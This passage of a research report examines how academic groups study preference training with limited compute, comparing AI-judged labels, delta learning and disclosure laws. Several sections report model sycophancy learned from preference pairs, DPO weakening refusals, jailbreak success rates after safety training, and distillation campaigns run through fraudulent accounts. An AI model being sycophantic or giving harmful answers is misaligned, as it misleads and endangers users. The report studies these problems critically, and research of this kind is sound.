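These times assume the most efficient settings. With default settings, the 1-billion-parameter model would take 41 days on four A100s instead of 18. A student who can wait several weeks could therefore pre-train a model of that size, but not several at 6.9 billion parameters, the size that both O'Brien et al. and Tice et al. used to test changes in pre-training data. Each of Tice et al.'s runs took about 20,000 H100-hours, which would be about 208 days on four H100s.

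Post-training is much cheaper than pretraining. Lambert told The Cognitive Revolution that SFT of an 8-billion-parameter model on a million prompts took about a day on 32 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price his interviewer assumed, that costs roughly $1,500. A DPO run took 6 to 12 hours on 16 to 32 GPUs, which would cost a few hundred dollars at the same price. On four H100s, SFT would take about eight days and DPO between one and four, assuming the work fit in memory and slowed in proportion to the number of GPUs.

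Those prices cover a single run with a recipe that already works. To find the recipe for Tülu 3, Ai2 trained about 1,000 models at the 8-billion-parameter scale, and Lambert estimated that the whole project cost more than $1 million. A group with four GPUs might manage a few dozen such runs in a year, so it has to choose its experiments carefully and can rarely repeat them to see how much the results vary by chance.

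*Resource Democratization* reported a survey of more than 500 AI researchers who were more worried about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute, with few differences between universities and companies. In a related survey, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that concern about access to compute was higher among people who already used a lot of it. Some of the less concerned researchers may work on problems that need little compute, while others may have settled on such problems because they lacked compute. A survey of satisfaction can't easily separate the two groups.

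### Public computing programmes

Governments give researchers some of the computing time they can't afford. The main American programme for AI is NAIRR, originally short for National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. CSET estimated its combined capacity at about 5,000 H100s, assuming every machine was in full use. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would give a million hours of H100 time, enough for 50 pre-training runs like those of Tice and colleagues if one field received all of it. Allen and Taufer report that by late 2026 the pilot had supported about 900 research teams and educators, in every area that uses AI.

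In September 2026, NSF began turning the NAIRR pilot into a longer-term programme. Hoke (2026), in *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, reports a $35 million award to the University of California San Diego for an operations centre that will coordinate other organisations' machines, run the portal researchers use to find them, and train users. According to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR formally, but the programme still had no permanent status. A separate $100 million programme will support up to ten regional hubs. NSF plans to spend its share on coordination and training, and expects states, universities, companies and donors to help provide the computers.

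Older support is less certain because the award that funds ACCESS, the programme through which American academics apply for time on shared research computers, ends in 2027. Richer institutions have also used such machines the most. From 2014 to 2023, the leading research universities accounted for about 71 percent of users and three quarters of the computing time.

Public money is unlikely to close the gap with companies. Ellen Zegura, acting head of NSF's computer science directorate, expects the agency to be "priced out of" the most advanced computing, FedScoop reports in *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have broad access to computing one level below that, close enough to the most advanced systems that they can test an idea there and then scale it up.

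The compute available to academics varies by country. Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that Swiss universities would soon share 10,000 H100s, twice CSET's estimate for the American pilot. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities run their own cluster, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026), but only five GPU-centred academic systems appear among the world's 500 fastest computers. Some clusters are open on request, others require a peer-reviewed proposal, and ten serve only particular research groups.

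Groups can't use this computing time to pay annotators. A group with a generous allocation can produce millions of AI-generated labels but can't afford a large set of human ones.

### The questions that fit the budget

The cheapest way to study preference training is to keep a public dataset and change the loss function. A student with a new version of DPO can download UltraFeedback, train a small model for a few hundred dollars, and compare the result with the original DPO. Many have done so. The lecture slides *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describe 2023 and 2024 as an "algorithm zoo" that included SimPO, ORPO, IPO and REBEL. By mid-2024, TRL, a popular training library, offered seven loss functions for DPO alone.

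Some of the improvements in this literature are probably luck. Suppose 20 new variants are all exactly as good as DPO, and each experiment has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing an improvement. The probability that at least one variant looks better is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If groups don't publish disappointing results, readers see only the lucky ones. Repeated runs on several datasets would expose most of the lucky results, but a small budget doesn't cover those runs.

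There is also evidence that changing the dataset can help more than changing the loss function. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a 2024 paper that Lambert co-wrote and summarised on Interconnects, tested datasets and algorithms on the same model, an instruction-trained version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. DPO raised the model's average score by 1.3 points with HH-RLHF and by 2.9 points with UltraFeedback. Replacing DPO with PPO, the older reinforcement learning method, while keeping UltraFeedback added another 1.2 points.

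The summary doesn't make clear whether the 2.9-point gain is measured from the instruction-trained model or comes on top of the first 1.3 points. Changing the dataset therefore added either 1.6 or 2.9 points, in both cases more than changing the algorithm did. Two other expensive ideas, a reward model with 70 billion parameters and extra reasoning prompts, brought no reliable improvement. Lambert concluded that variants of the algorithm usually differ less than popular datasets do. This may not hold generally, because the experiment compared two algorithms on one base model, and a dataset can look better just because its prompts resemble the tests. But Djuhera and colleagues' later comparison of five datasets also shows how much the data matters.

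Lambert told The Cognitive Revolution that PPO was probably slightly better than DPO, but that effort would do more good if it went into data. Ai2 built Tülu 3 on that reasoning. Most academic groups can't afford to buy human comparisons, but they can improve their data by filtering and combining public datasets, as Djuhera and colleagues did, or by having open models write new answers to old prompts.

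Evaluation is a better fit for a small budget, because measuring a preference takes far fewer comparisons than training a model on it. Say a researcher wants to know how often people choose a flattering answer over a plain one. With $n$ independent comparisons and a true share $p$, the 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. A thousand comparisons would cost $5,000 to $20,000 at Lambert's prices. The result would hold only for the kinds of prompts and people in the sample, whereas a company training an assistant needs comparisons that cover everything its users might ask.

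Interpretability research is also affordable, because a researcher can download a small model, record its activations on one machine and study them for months without training anything large. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of respondents used their GPUs to analyse models, and between 70 and 80 percent used them for fine-tuning, running finished models or training small ones. Only 17 percent pre-trained language or vision models, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

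Many groups also test closed models through their interfaces, which requires no GPUs. Hao and colleagues found that researchers most often studied Meta's open-weight Llama models, followed by OpenAI's GPT models. Of the papers, 48.7 percent dealt with models in use, 36.1 percent with post-training and 13.3 percent with pre-training. Most outsiders can study the strongest models only through an interface. Researchers can use these tests to find that a model flatters its users, but they cannot change the training data to see whether the flattery stops.

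Research done on modest hardware can still be influential. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware in Chen and colleagues' data had 84 to 90 percent of all the reported computing power each year, but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentiles in a paper's citation ranking, after adjustment for factors such as topic and year. These results are encouraging for students with only a few GPUs, but they are weaker evidence that compute doesn't limit alignment research, because researchers pick questions that their machines can answer, and citation counts leave out the experiments that were never run.

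### Work that companies have adopted

DPO is the clearest case of inexpensive research that spread to industry. Rafailov and colleagues developed it at Stanford and tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Ai2 then showed with Tülu 2 that it still worked at 70 billion. According to Lambert, Meta used it for the Llama 3.1 assistants, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. The method spread because companies could easily try it on preference data they already had.

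Evaluation tools have spread in the same way. RewardBench, Ai2's first test for reward models, needed no new training method or large dataset. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that people at Apple, Google, Databricks, Perplexity, Nvidia and Cohere had confirmed using it within months of its release. He helped make RewardBench, so he isn't a neutral source, and the companies' use of it doesn't show that it changed any product. But his explanation is plausible, since nobody had built a general test for reward models before and the code was simple. Chatbot Arena, another academic project, became important enough that companies tested unreleased models on it.

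Geng and Lambert describe the small study behind delta learning, the shortcut that Ai2 later used for about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs. They took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that solved 76.0 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and trained it on answers from two weaker models.

| Training | GSM8K score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model | 70.3% |
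| SFT on answers from a 1-billion-parameter model | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the first model's answers to the second's | 81.5% |

Training the student to imitate either model made it worse, but training it on the difference between their answers improved it. It ended up scoring higher than both models, the larger of which scored 75.7 percent. If the difference between two answers matters more than the quality of the better one, a group without money for strong models or human judges can make useful preference data from two small open models. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 team arrived at a similar setup.

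Olmo 3 comes from a nonprofit that publishes its methods, so it isn't evidence of what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI use. Those companies could have adopted delta learning, or tried it and dropped it, without anyone outside knowing.

### Whether small-scale findings carry over

Many people in industry doubt that results from small models and old datasets apply to the strongest systems. Leading models are far larger, go through more training stages, and learn from private data that public datasets may not resemble. If small-scale results don't carry over, academics could use better public data to write papers, but it wouldn't help them understand the leading models.

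Several results support the objection. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that PPO beat DPO on Llama 2, but Lambert reported that early attempts with other base models hadn't had the same success. People in industry had told him privately that PPO beat DPO by "well more than 5%", compared with the 1.2 points his team found. The companies may have used different tests or been better at PPO. Random rewards are a starker example, because their effect didn't carry over even to other small models. They greatly improved Qwen's mathematics but did little for Llama or OLMo models of similar size.

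Old preference data can also give misleading results. DPO on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF made Olmo 3 less safe, but a student who measured the effect of HH-RLHF on a 2022 model might have found that it made the model safer.

Using delta learning in Olmo 3 brought problems that hadn't come up in the original study. Geng and Lambert report that some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Others did better on tests for invented facts but seemed to invent more in conversation, which the team traced to a bias towards long answers. The stages of training also interacted. One SFT model scored lower than another, but scored much higher after both had been through DPO. A researcher who studies preference training alone, from one fixed starting model, can't see such reversals. Blank and colleagues later traced much of Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement to the delta-learning pairs,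 a more serious side effect that the mathematics scores in the original experiment didn't reveal.

Some other results have held up as models grew. DPO worked over a nearly 70-fold range of sizes. Ai2 tuned the Tülu 3 recipe on 8-billion-parameter models and then confirmed it at 70 billion. The recipe overtook Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant at the smaller size first, and at the larger size a couple of weeks later. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Ai2's preference data weakened refusals of harmful requests in all four models they tried, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Experiments on small models can even underestimate an effect. In Minder and colleagues' study, adding comments about values throughout pre-training, rather than only at the end, gave an advantage in moral dilemmas that was several times greater for the larger models.

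All of this evidence comes from open models, and little of it from models with more than 70 billion parameters, so it can't establish what happens inside a closed frontier model. But this limitation matters much less for some kinds of research than others. If an academic group publishes a new training method, a company can try it on its own model and lose little more than the price of a training run if it fails. The same is true of a new test or a way of finding bad preference pairs. The academics only have to produce ideas worth trying, and a leading company has used at least one of their methods on its largest model.

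The cause of a behaviour may differ between models. Yang and colleagues find that most of the sycophancy in three small models appears during supervised fine-tuning, but this may not be true of GPT or Claude, whose developers collect far more human feedback. Outsiders could check only if the companies released checkpoints from each stage of training. The companies could run the same tests on their own checkpoints in much less time than training took, and publish the scores without releasing weights or preference data.

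## Labels from AI models in place of human labels

Academic groups that can't afford human comparisons usually have a language model judge the answers instead. Lambert writes on Interconnects that a label from a model costs less than one cent. At that price, labelling Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs would cost less than $2,600, compared with at least $1.3 million for human labels. In his experience, using a model as the judge became possible only with models of about GPT-4's ability.

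### From prompts to labelled pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the *UltraFeedback* dataset using prompts from six public datasets, including conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and questions built on false premises. For each prompt, they had four models write answers, chosen at random from a pool of 17 ranging from small open models to GPT-4. They included large and small models from the same families so that a family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

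GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. It received a written description of what each score meant, and it scored all four answers together so that the same standard would apply to each. If one answer gets 5, 4, 4 and 5 (an average of 4.5) and another gets 3, 4, 4 and 3 (an average of 3.5), the first becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one.

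Ai2 followed similar steps for Tülu 3, using about 271,000 prompts, a pool of 22 models and GPT-4o as the judge. It then trained its SFT model on the pairs with DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000, nearly four times what Lambert's price would suggest. The two figures may count different things, because the judge scores several answers to produce each pair. With four answers per prompt, $10,000 comes to about 0.9 cents per answer. Even $10,000 is under one percent of what human labels would cost.

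### Preference data without a judge

The Tülu 3 recipe needs strong models to write the answers and another strong model to judge them. Delta learning needs neither, because it uses answers from two small models and labels the larger model's answer as preferred. In the mathematics example from the previous section, this improved a student model that already outscored both models that wrote its training answers.

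Geng and colleagues also tried this at full scale. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced all the preference pairs. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

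GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5 percent of the pairs from the best combination. Replacing the size-based labels with GPT-4o's for those pairs gave an average benchmark score of 62.9, which was no measurable improvement.

A simpler experiment shows what DPO learns from such pairs. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, since the model was copying its examples. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the labels so that two headings beat three lowered it to 1.1. DPO learned the direction of the difference and moved the model far beyond anything in the data. A student model can surpass its teachers in this way, but a small unwanted difference between the teachers'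 answers can also grow into a large one.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for a simple classifier, in which each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions and $\theta^*$ is the correct direction. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. A cosine of 1 means a perfect model. Training moves the student along $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, the difference between the two teachers' directions, each scaled to length one. Since

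$$v \cdot \theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0,$$

the move always has a part that points the right way, however bad both teachers are. The rest of the move could still reinforce the student's own mistakes. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,(e_0 \cdot e_v),$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are at right angles to $\theta^*$. In a space with many dimensions, two random errors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, which makes the right-hand side small. If the student is 80 percent accurate and the teachers 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of randomly drawn pairs of teachers would help it once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

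The "randomly drawn" assumption is weak. Real language models learn from overlapping text, so they are likely to share mistakes, and two models from one company can differ in habits unrelated to quality.

### When two models are not enough

In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues reported much worse results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the prompts from OLMo 2 1B's preference data, which Ai2 had made using many models and an AI judge. They then had pairs of models write new answers, and the larger model's answer was always the chosen one. The table shows how DPO changed OLMo 2 1B's scores, in percentage points.

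| Preference data | Following instructions | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, AI judge | +7.79 | +4.53 | +0.60 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
| Two models, no judge (average over several pairs) | −0.31 | +0.34 | −1.12 | +0.50 | −0.14 |

The team also trained six other models with up to 8 billion parameters. The judged data improved all of them on average. Answers from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B made half of them worse and helped the rest much less than the judged data did.

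Curci and colleagues blame habits that identify the writer. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller one uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who saw only that feature, and tossed a coin when it was no help, could pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the label always favors the larger model's answer, and the larger model uses bullet points 80 percent of the time and the smaller one 30 percent, then choosing the answer with bullet points matches the label 75 percent of the time, with random guesses when both or neither have them. This accuracy doesn't depend on what the answers say. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because they have the same bias. When the answers come from many models and a judge labels them, bullet points appear in both preferred and rejected answers.

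Real pairs do have such biases. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82 percent of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in 55 percent of the original pairs. Length can't be the whole explanation, because pairs from the OLMo 2 family had almost no length bias and still gave poor results. For school mathematics questions, the team trained a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs. It ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83 percent of the time for an OLMo 2 model pair, and every time for another model pair.

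The team didn't remove these habits and retrain, so the evidence that they caused the poor results is indirect. It also tested whether more writers would help by sorting nine models into three levels of ability and pairing answers from different levels, still without a judge. This worked better than a single pair of writers for three of the four students tested. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. The gains were still well below those from judged data. They were largest on the instruction-following benchmark, which the team had also used to help rank the nine models, so greater variety may not be the only reason for the gains.

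The two studies don't contradict each other directly. Curci and colleagues used neither Tülu 3's SFT model nor the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best for it, and most of their student models had already finished post-training. Geng and colleagues had also seen delta learning fail. Tülu 3 got worse when Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B version wrote the rejected ones. A group that wants to use delta learning should first check its chosen pair of models against a small set of judged data. AI judging is already cheap, so delta learning appeals to an academic group mainly because it works without a leading company's model.

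### What a student takes over from its teachers

Benchmark scores show whether AI-labelled data makes a model more capable, but not what else the model learns from it. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) studied which brands a model recommends, a behaviour nobody had meant to teach.

One researcher asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models usually named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked for a recommendation and then which one they would pick. The most common answer changed between the two approaches in 26 of the 42 categories, mostly from a market leader to a smaller or more specialised brand, such as from Chrome to Firefox.

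To find out when this happens in training, Parikh gave checkpoints of three Ai2 models a list of three brands and measured how likely each checkpoint was to choose the recommended brand over the famous one. Supervised fine-tuning had little effect on the choice. DPO raised the recommended brand's share by 24 points in Olmo 3 7B, 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tülu 3 8B.

Because the preference data is public, he could search it for requests for advice about these products. In Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs, he found the recommended brand in three chosen answers and one rejected answer. Preferences unrelated to brands also changed. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5 percent as a base model, 27 percent after SFT and 67 percent after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72 to 6 percent over the same stages.

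Parikh suspects that the models pick up the brand preferences of whichever model judged which answers were better. He could partly test this for Tülu 3, which had a single judge. In categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the base model's preferred one, DPO moved Tülu 3 towards GPT-4o's choice by 8 points, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 14. This result is suggestive, but he had to use the current GPT-4o rather than the August 2024 version that labelled the data. GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers in Tülu 3's pool, so the preferences could have come from the text as well as from the scores. All three models come from one laboratory. For Olmo 3 7B, the timing of the change also depends on how it is measured, since the brands the model named in its answers changed during reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

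The result resembles Blank and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs that contained almost no examples of giving in to a user. A preference for Brooks is harmless, but a model could pick up a judge's political leanings or standards for acceptable risk in the same way. Nobody has shown this for these datasets, but searching them for the relevant words wouldn't rule it out.

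Safety training gives a more serious example. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs built from the same 10,000 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, then tried to get the models to give harmful answers. The table shows how often they succeeded with three of the models.

| Preference pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
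|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| An answer people had chosen over the model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% |
| The dataset's original pairs, labelled by people | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |

Using GPT-4o's answers as the standard was among the worst methods for making a model safer. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. When the team repeated the comparison with general prompts from UltraFeedback, each model's average scores differed by at most two points across methods.

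The second row shows that the problem isn't specific to AI-written or AI-chosen data, since human-selected answers did just as badly when the team paired them with the model's own. In both rows, the chosen and rejected answers came from different sources, and a simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. The model could satisfy DPO by learning to sound like the other source instead of learning what makes an answer safe. Curci and colleagues explain the failures of delta learning in a similar way. But the attack success rate hardly improved when Wang and colleagues matched the answers' length or relevance, or removed odd formatting, so none of those features alone explains the problem.

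The bottom row is the study's best evidence for AI labels, because that method beat the human-labelled pairs for all six models. But the method changed both the answers and the judge, so the result can't show that a reward model judges safety better than people do. Testing that would require having people rank the model's own answers.

The results also depend on GPT-4o, which judged whether each attack had succeeded. Wang and colleagues included a cruder measure based on stock refusal phrases. By that measure, attacks on the Mistral model in the bottom row succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent according to GPT-4o. A reply can be harmless without containing a refusal, so GPT-4o may well be closer to the truth, but the gap is so large that it would help to have people read the 100 replies.

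### Depending on the companies' models

A group that uses a company's model as its judge also needs the company's permission. In January 2025, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that researchers worried less than before about OpenAI's terms on training competing models, and that learning from stronger models' outputs had become a basic part of post-training. Since then, AI companies have begun to treat some training on their models' outputs as an attack.

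Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but says these exchanges broke Anthropic's terms and its ban on access from certain regions. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) names the same three companies as Anthropic, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

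China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for early training data. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people have accused the American companies themselves of training on others' work without permission.

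Some of the disputed activity is ordinary AI feedback. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic attributes just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and that in some of them Claude graded answers against a rubric, which is useful for training reward models. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 in much the same way. A university that asked Claude to judge 260,000 pairs, one at a time, would send more requests than DeepSeek allegedly did.

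The university would presumably act legitimately, using its real name and an account it was entitled to, but automatic defences work from traffic patterns. Anthropic identified the campaigns partly by their large volume and their narrow, repetitive prompts, and labelling a preference dataset produces the same pattern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists educational and research accounts among those that now face stricter verification. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. How often such measures also stop or slow academic work is unknown.

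Publishing labels from a closed model can also create legal risk. A rule against training competing models on a model's outputs could cover scores as well as written answers. Even if a research group doesn't compete with anyone, a company could train a commercial assistant on the preference dataset it releases. The group can't control this, so it may decide that releasing the labels isn't worth the risk.

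A judge's reasoning is also getting harder to access. UltraFeedback includes GPT-4's stated reasons for its scores, which let others see what standard it applied. A newer model may reason at length before giving a verdict, but American companies now guard that reasoning because competitors can train on it. Anthropic has built tools to detect attempts to extract it. A researcher who wants to know why a judge prefers flattering answers would naturally ask it to reason step by step, and that request may look like an attempt to copy the model.

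### What open-weight judges change

A judge with downloadable weights solves several of these problems. Researchers can keep the exact version that labelled a dataset, which Parikh could not do with GPT-4o. No company can cut off access or notice unusual traffic. Researchers can also see the judge's full reasoning and the probabilities behind each verdict, which show how close the decision was. Delta learning needs only two small open models, such as the Qwen and Llama pairs that Geng and colleagues used.

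Even with open weights, researchers can't tell where a judge's standards came from. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so they can measure Qwen's preferences but can't trace them. The American agencies also allege that Alibaba improved Qwen by distilling American models. If they are right, a researcher who switches from GPT-4o to Qwen to avoid depending on an American company may still be passing on some of that company's preferences indirectly. With a fully open judge, researchers could trace a preference back through the judge's training, but not past data that another model had written or judged.

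### Whether people are still needed

The evidence so far suggests that AI labels can replace human ones for raising benchmark scores. Tülu 3 was a leading open model of its size and used no purchased human comparisons. But Lambert wrote in January 2025 that all the leading laboratories still used human data for parts of post-training, including evaluation. They could easily have afforded to label everything with AI, so they presumably thought human data added something that AI labels did not.

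The claim that AI labels make human data unnecessary depends mostly on how well AI and human labels agree. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would match another judge a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. It matched the majority of the three students 68.6 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects people's collective preferences better than individual people do.

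An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still ignore a minority's preferences. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer short answers and 30 percent prefer long ones. Two people picked at random agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A judge that always prefers the short answer agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time, so it seems more reliable than the people, although it never sides with the minority. Such a judge would show high agreement with individuals and even higher agreement with the majority. A model trained on its labels would give everyone short answers.

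A researcher could tell the judge to answer as a member of a particular group, such as older people or people from another country. But to check whether it does so accurately, the researcher needs judgements from actual members of that group. PRISM has these for some groups, while UltraFeedback has none.

Results from UltraFeedback's reward model suggest that standards differ between groups of people. Cui and colleagues trained one version on GPT-4's scores alone and another on those scores plus three public datasets of human preferences. The table shows how often each version predicted people's choices.

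| Human preferences to predict | GPT-4's scores only | With human data added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI's summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI's WebGPT (not in the training data) | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Human data helped where the training and test labels came from the same source, and did almost nothing for WebGPT. This could mean that human labels add nothing general beyond what a model learns from GPT-4's scores. It also means that GPT-4's scores missed something about what each of the other groups wanted, which labels from those groups supplied. Part of this missing information may concern the kind of text in each dataset rather than the people who judged it.

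People are also needed to catch errors that an AI judge makes but people don't. In a later comparison on 266 of the pairs, GPT-4 and the students preferred Cui and colleagues' models at similar rates overall (67.3 and 64.3 percent), but their rates differed much more on individual benchmarks. On difficult instructions, the students preferred the models 68.1 percent of the time and GPT-4 only 57.1 percent. On everyday conversations, the figures were 46.3 and 61.0 percent. These differences largely cancelled out in the average because they ran in opposite directions. For the reasoning questions, the team had an expert work out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students' votes, not GPT-4's.

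Systematic labelling errors can harm a reward model more than random ones, even when they are less frequent. If people mislabel 35 percent of pairs at random, a reward model trained on many pairs can still learn the right standard because the errors cancel out. If an AI judge mislabels only 20 percent, but always by preferring a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model learns to prefer confidence in those cases, and more labels reinforce that preference. People make systematic errors too, and favour long answers much as AI judges do. Comparing human and AI labels can expose errors only where the two differ, so it misses shared ones, such as approving of an answer because it includes links that nobody has opened. Finding those requires someone to check the facts, which takes longer and costs more than collecting a quick preference.

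A few thousand human judgements on answers that an AI judge has already scored would be enough to show where the two differ, and for which groups of people. A fairer test of the whole claim would keep the prompts and answers fixed, have both people and an AI judge label them, and train one model on each set of labels. Geng and colleagues ran this experiment with labels from GPT-4o and labels based on model size, but not human labels. A version with human labels would also have to measure sycophancy, safety and differences between groups, because the benchmarks in their study barely distinguished between the two sets of labels.

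## Ways to give outsiders data or access

Academic groups can use AI labels to make preference data cheaply, but they can't learn from that data how ChatGPT or Claude came to behave as they do. Lawmakers, researchers and funders have tried several ways to give outsiders more data or access. The table compares these approaches by the research each makes possible and whether it covers the leading companies' models.

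| Remedy | Search the data for test questions | Remove examples and retrain | Study how people's preferences differ | Reaches the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | No | No | No | Yes |
| Open pool of feedback | Only within the pool | Only for models trained on the pool | Yes | No |
| Fully open model | Yes | Yes | Only if it comes with human labels and details of the annotators | No |
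| Access on a company's terms | Only if the company includes the data | Only if the company does the retraining | Only if the company includes the labels | Yes |

### What the disclosure laws require

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and models substantially changed by fine-tuning. It has no general exemption for small developers or open-weight models, so a university group that offers the public a fine-tuned chatbot may have to comply too. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it by suing under its unfair competition law.

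Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, lists the twelve topics a summary must address. They include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The topic closest to preference data is a description of the types of data points, including "the types of labels used". Developers don't have to say who the annotators were, what instructions they had or how often they disagreed.

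OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries of their training data that list broad categories but don't name any datasets. The categories are public information, data from partners, data from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data. Anthropic also says it gathers public pages with a general-purpose web crawler, and OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. For someone studying sycophancy, the summaries show that people judged some answers, but not which answers or when.

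The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content on an official template. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* calls the template "deliberately modest". The campaign group Open Future had proposed a stricter one. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the official version's coverage of every stage from pre-training to alignment, but objects that it requires only broad ranges for data sizes and very little information about licensed data.

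### Who has complied in Europe

The European duty to publish training data summaries began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce it. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed the five summaries they could find in March 2026. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which earned top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, and the reviewers found none from any other leading developer.

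Some companies had written a paragraph or two in their model documentation instead. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Mistral's description, which reads much like the California summaries. It lists public internet data, licensed datasets, synthetic data and conversations from Mistral's products.

Five summaries are a small sample, and developers who already publish their data are the most likely to file early. But the review shows that small teams can meet the requirement, so it is hard for a large company to claim that the work is too burdensome.

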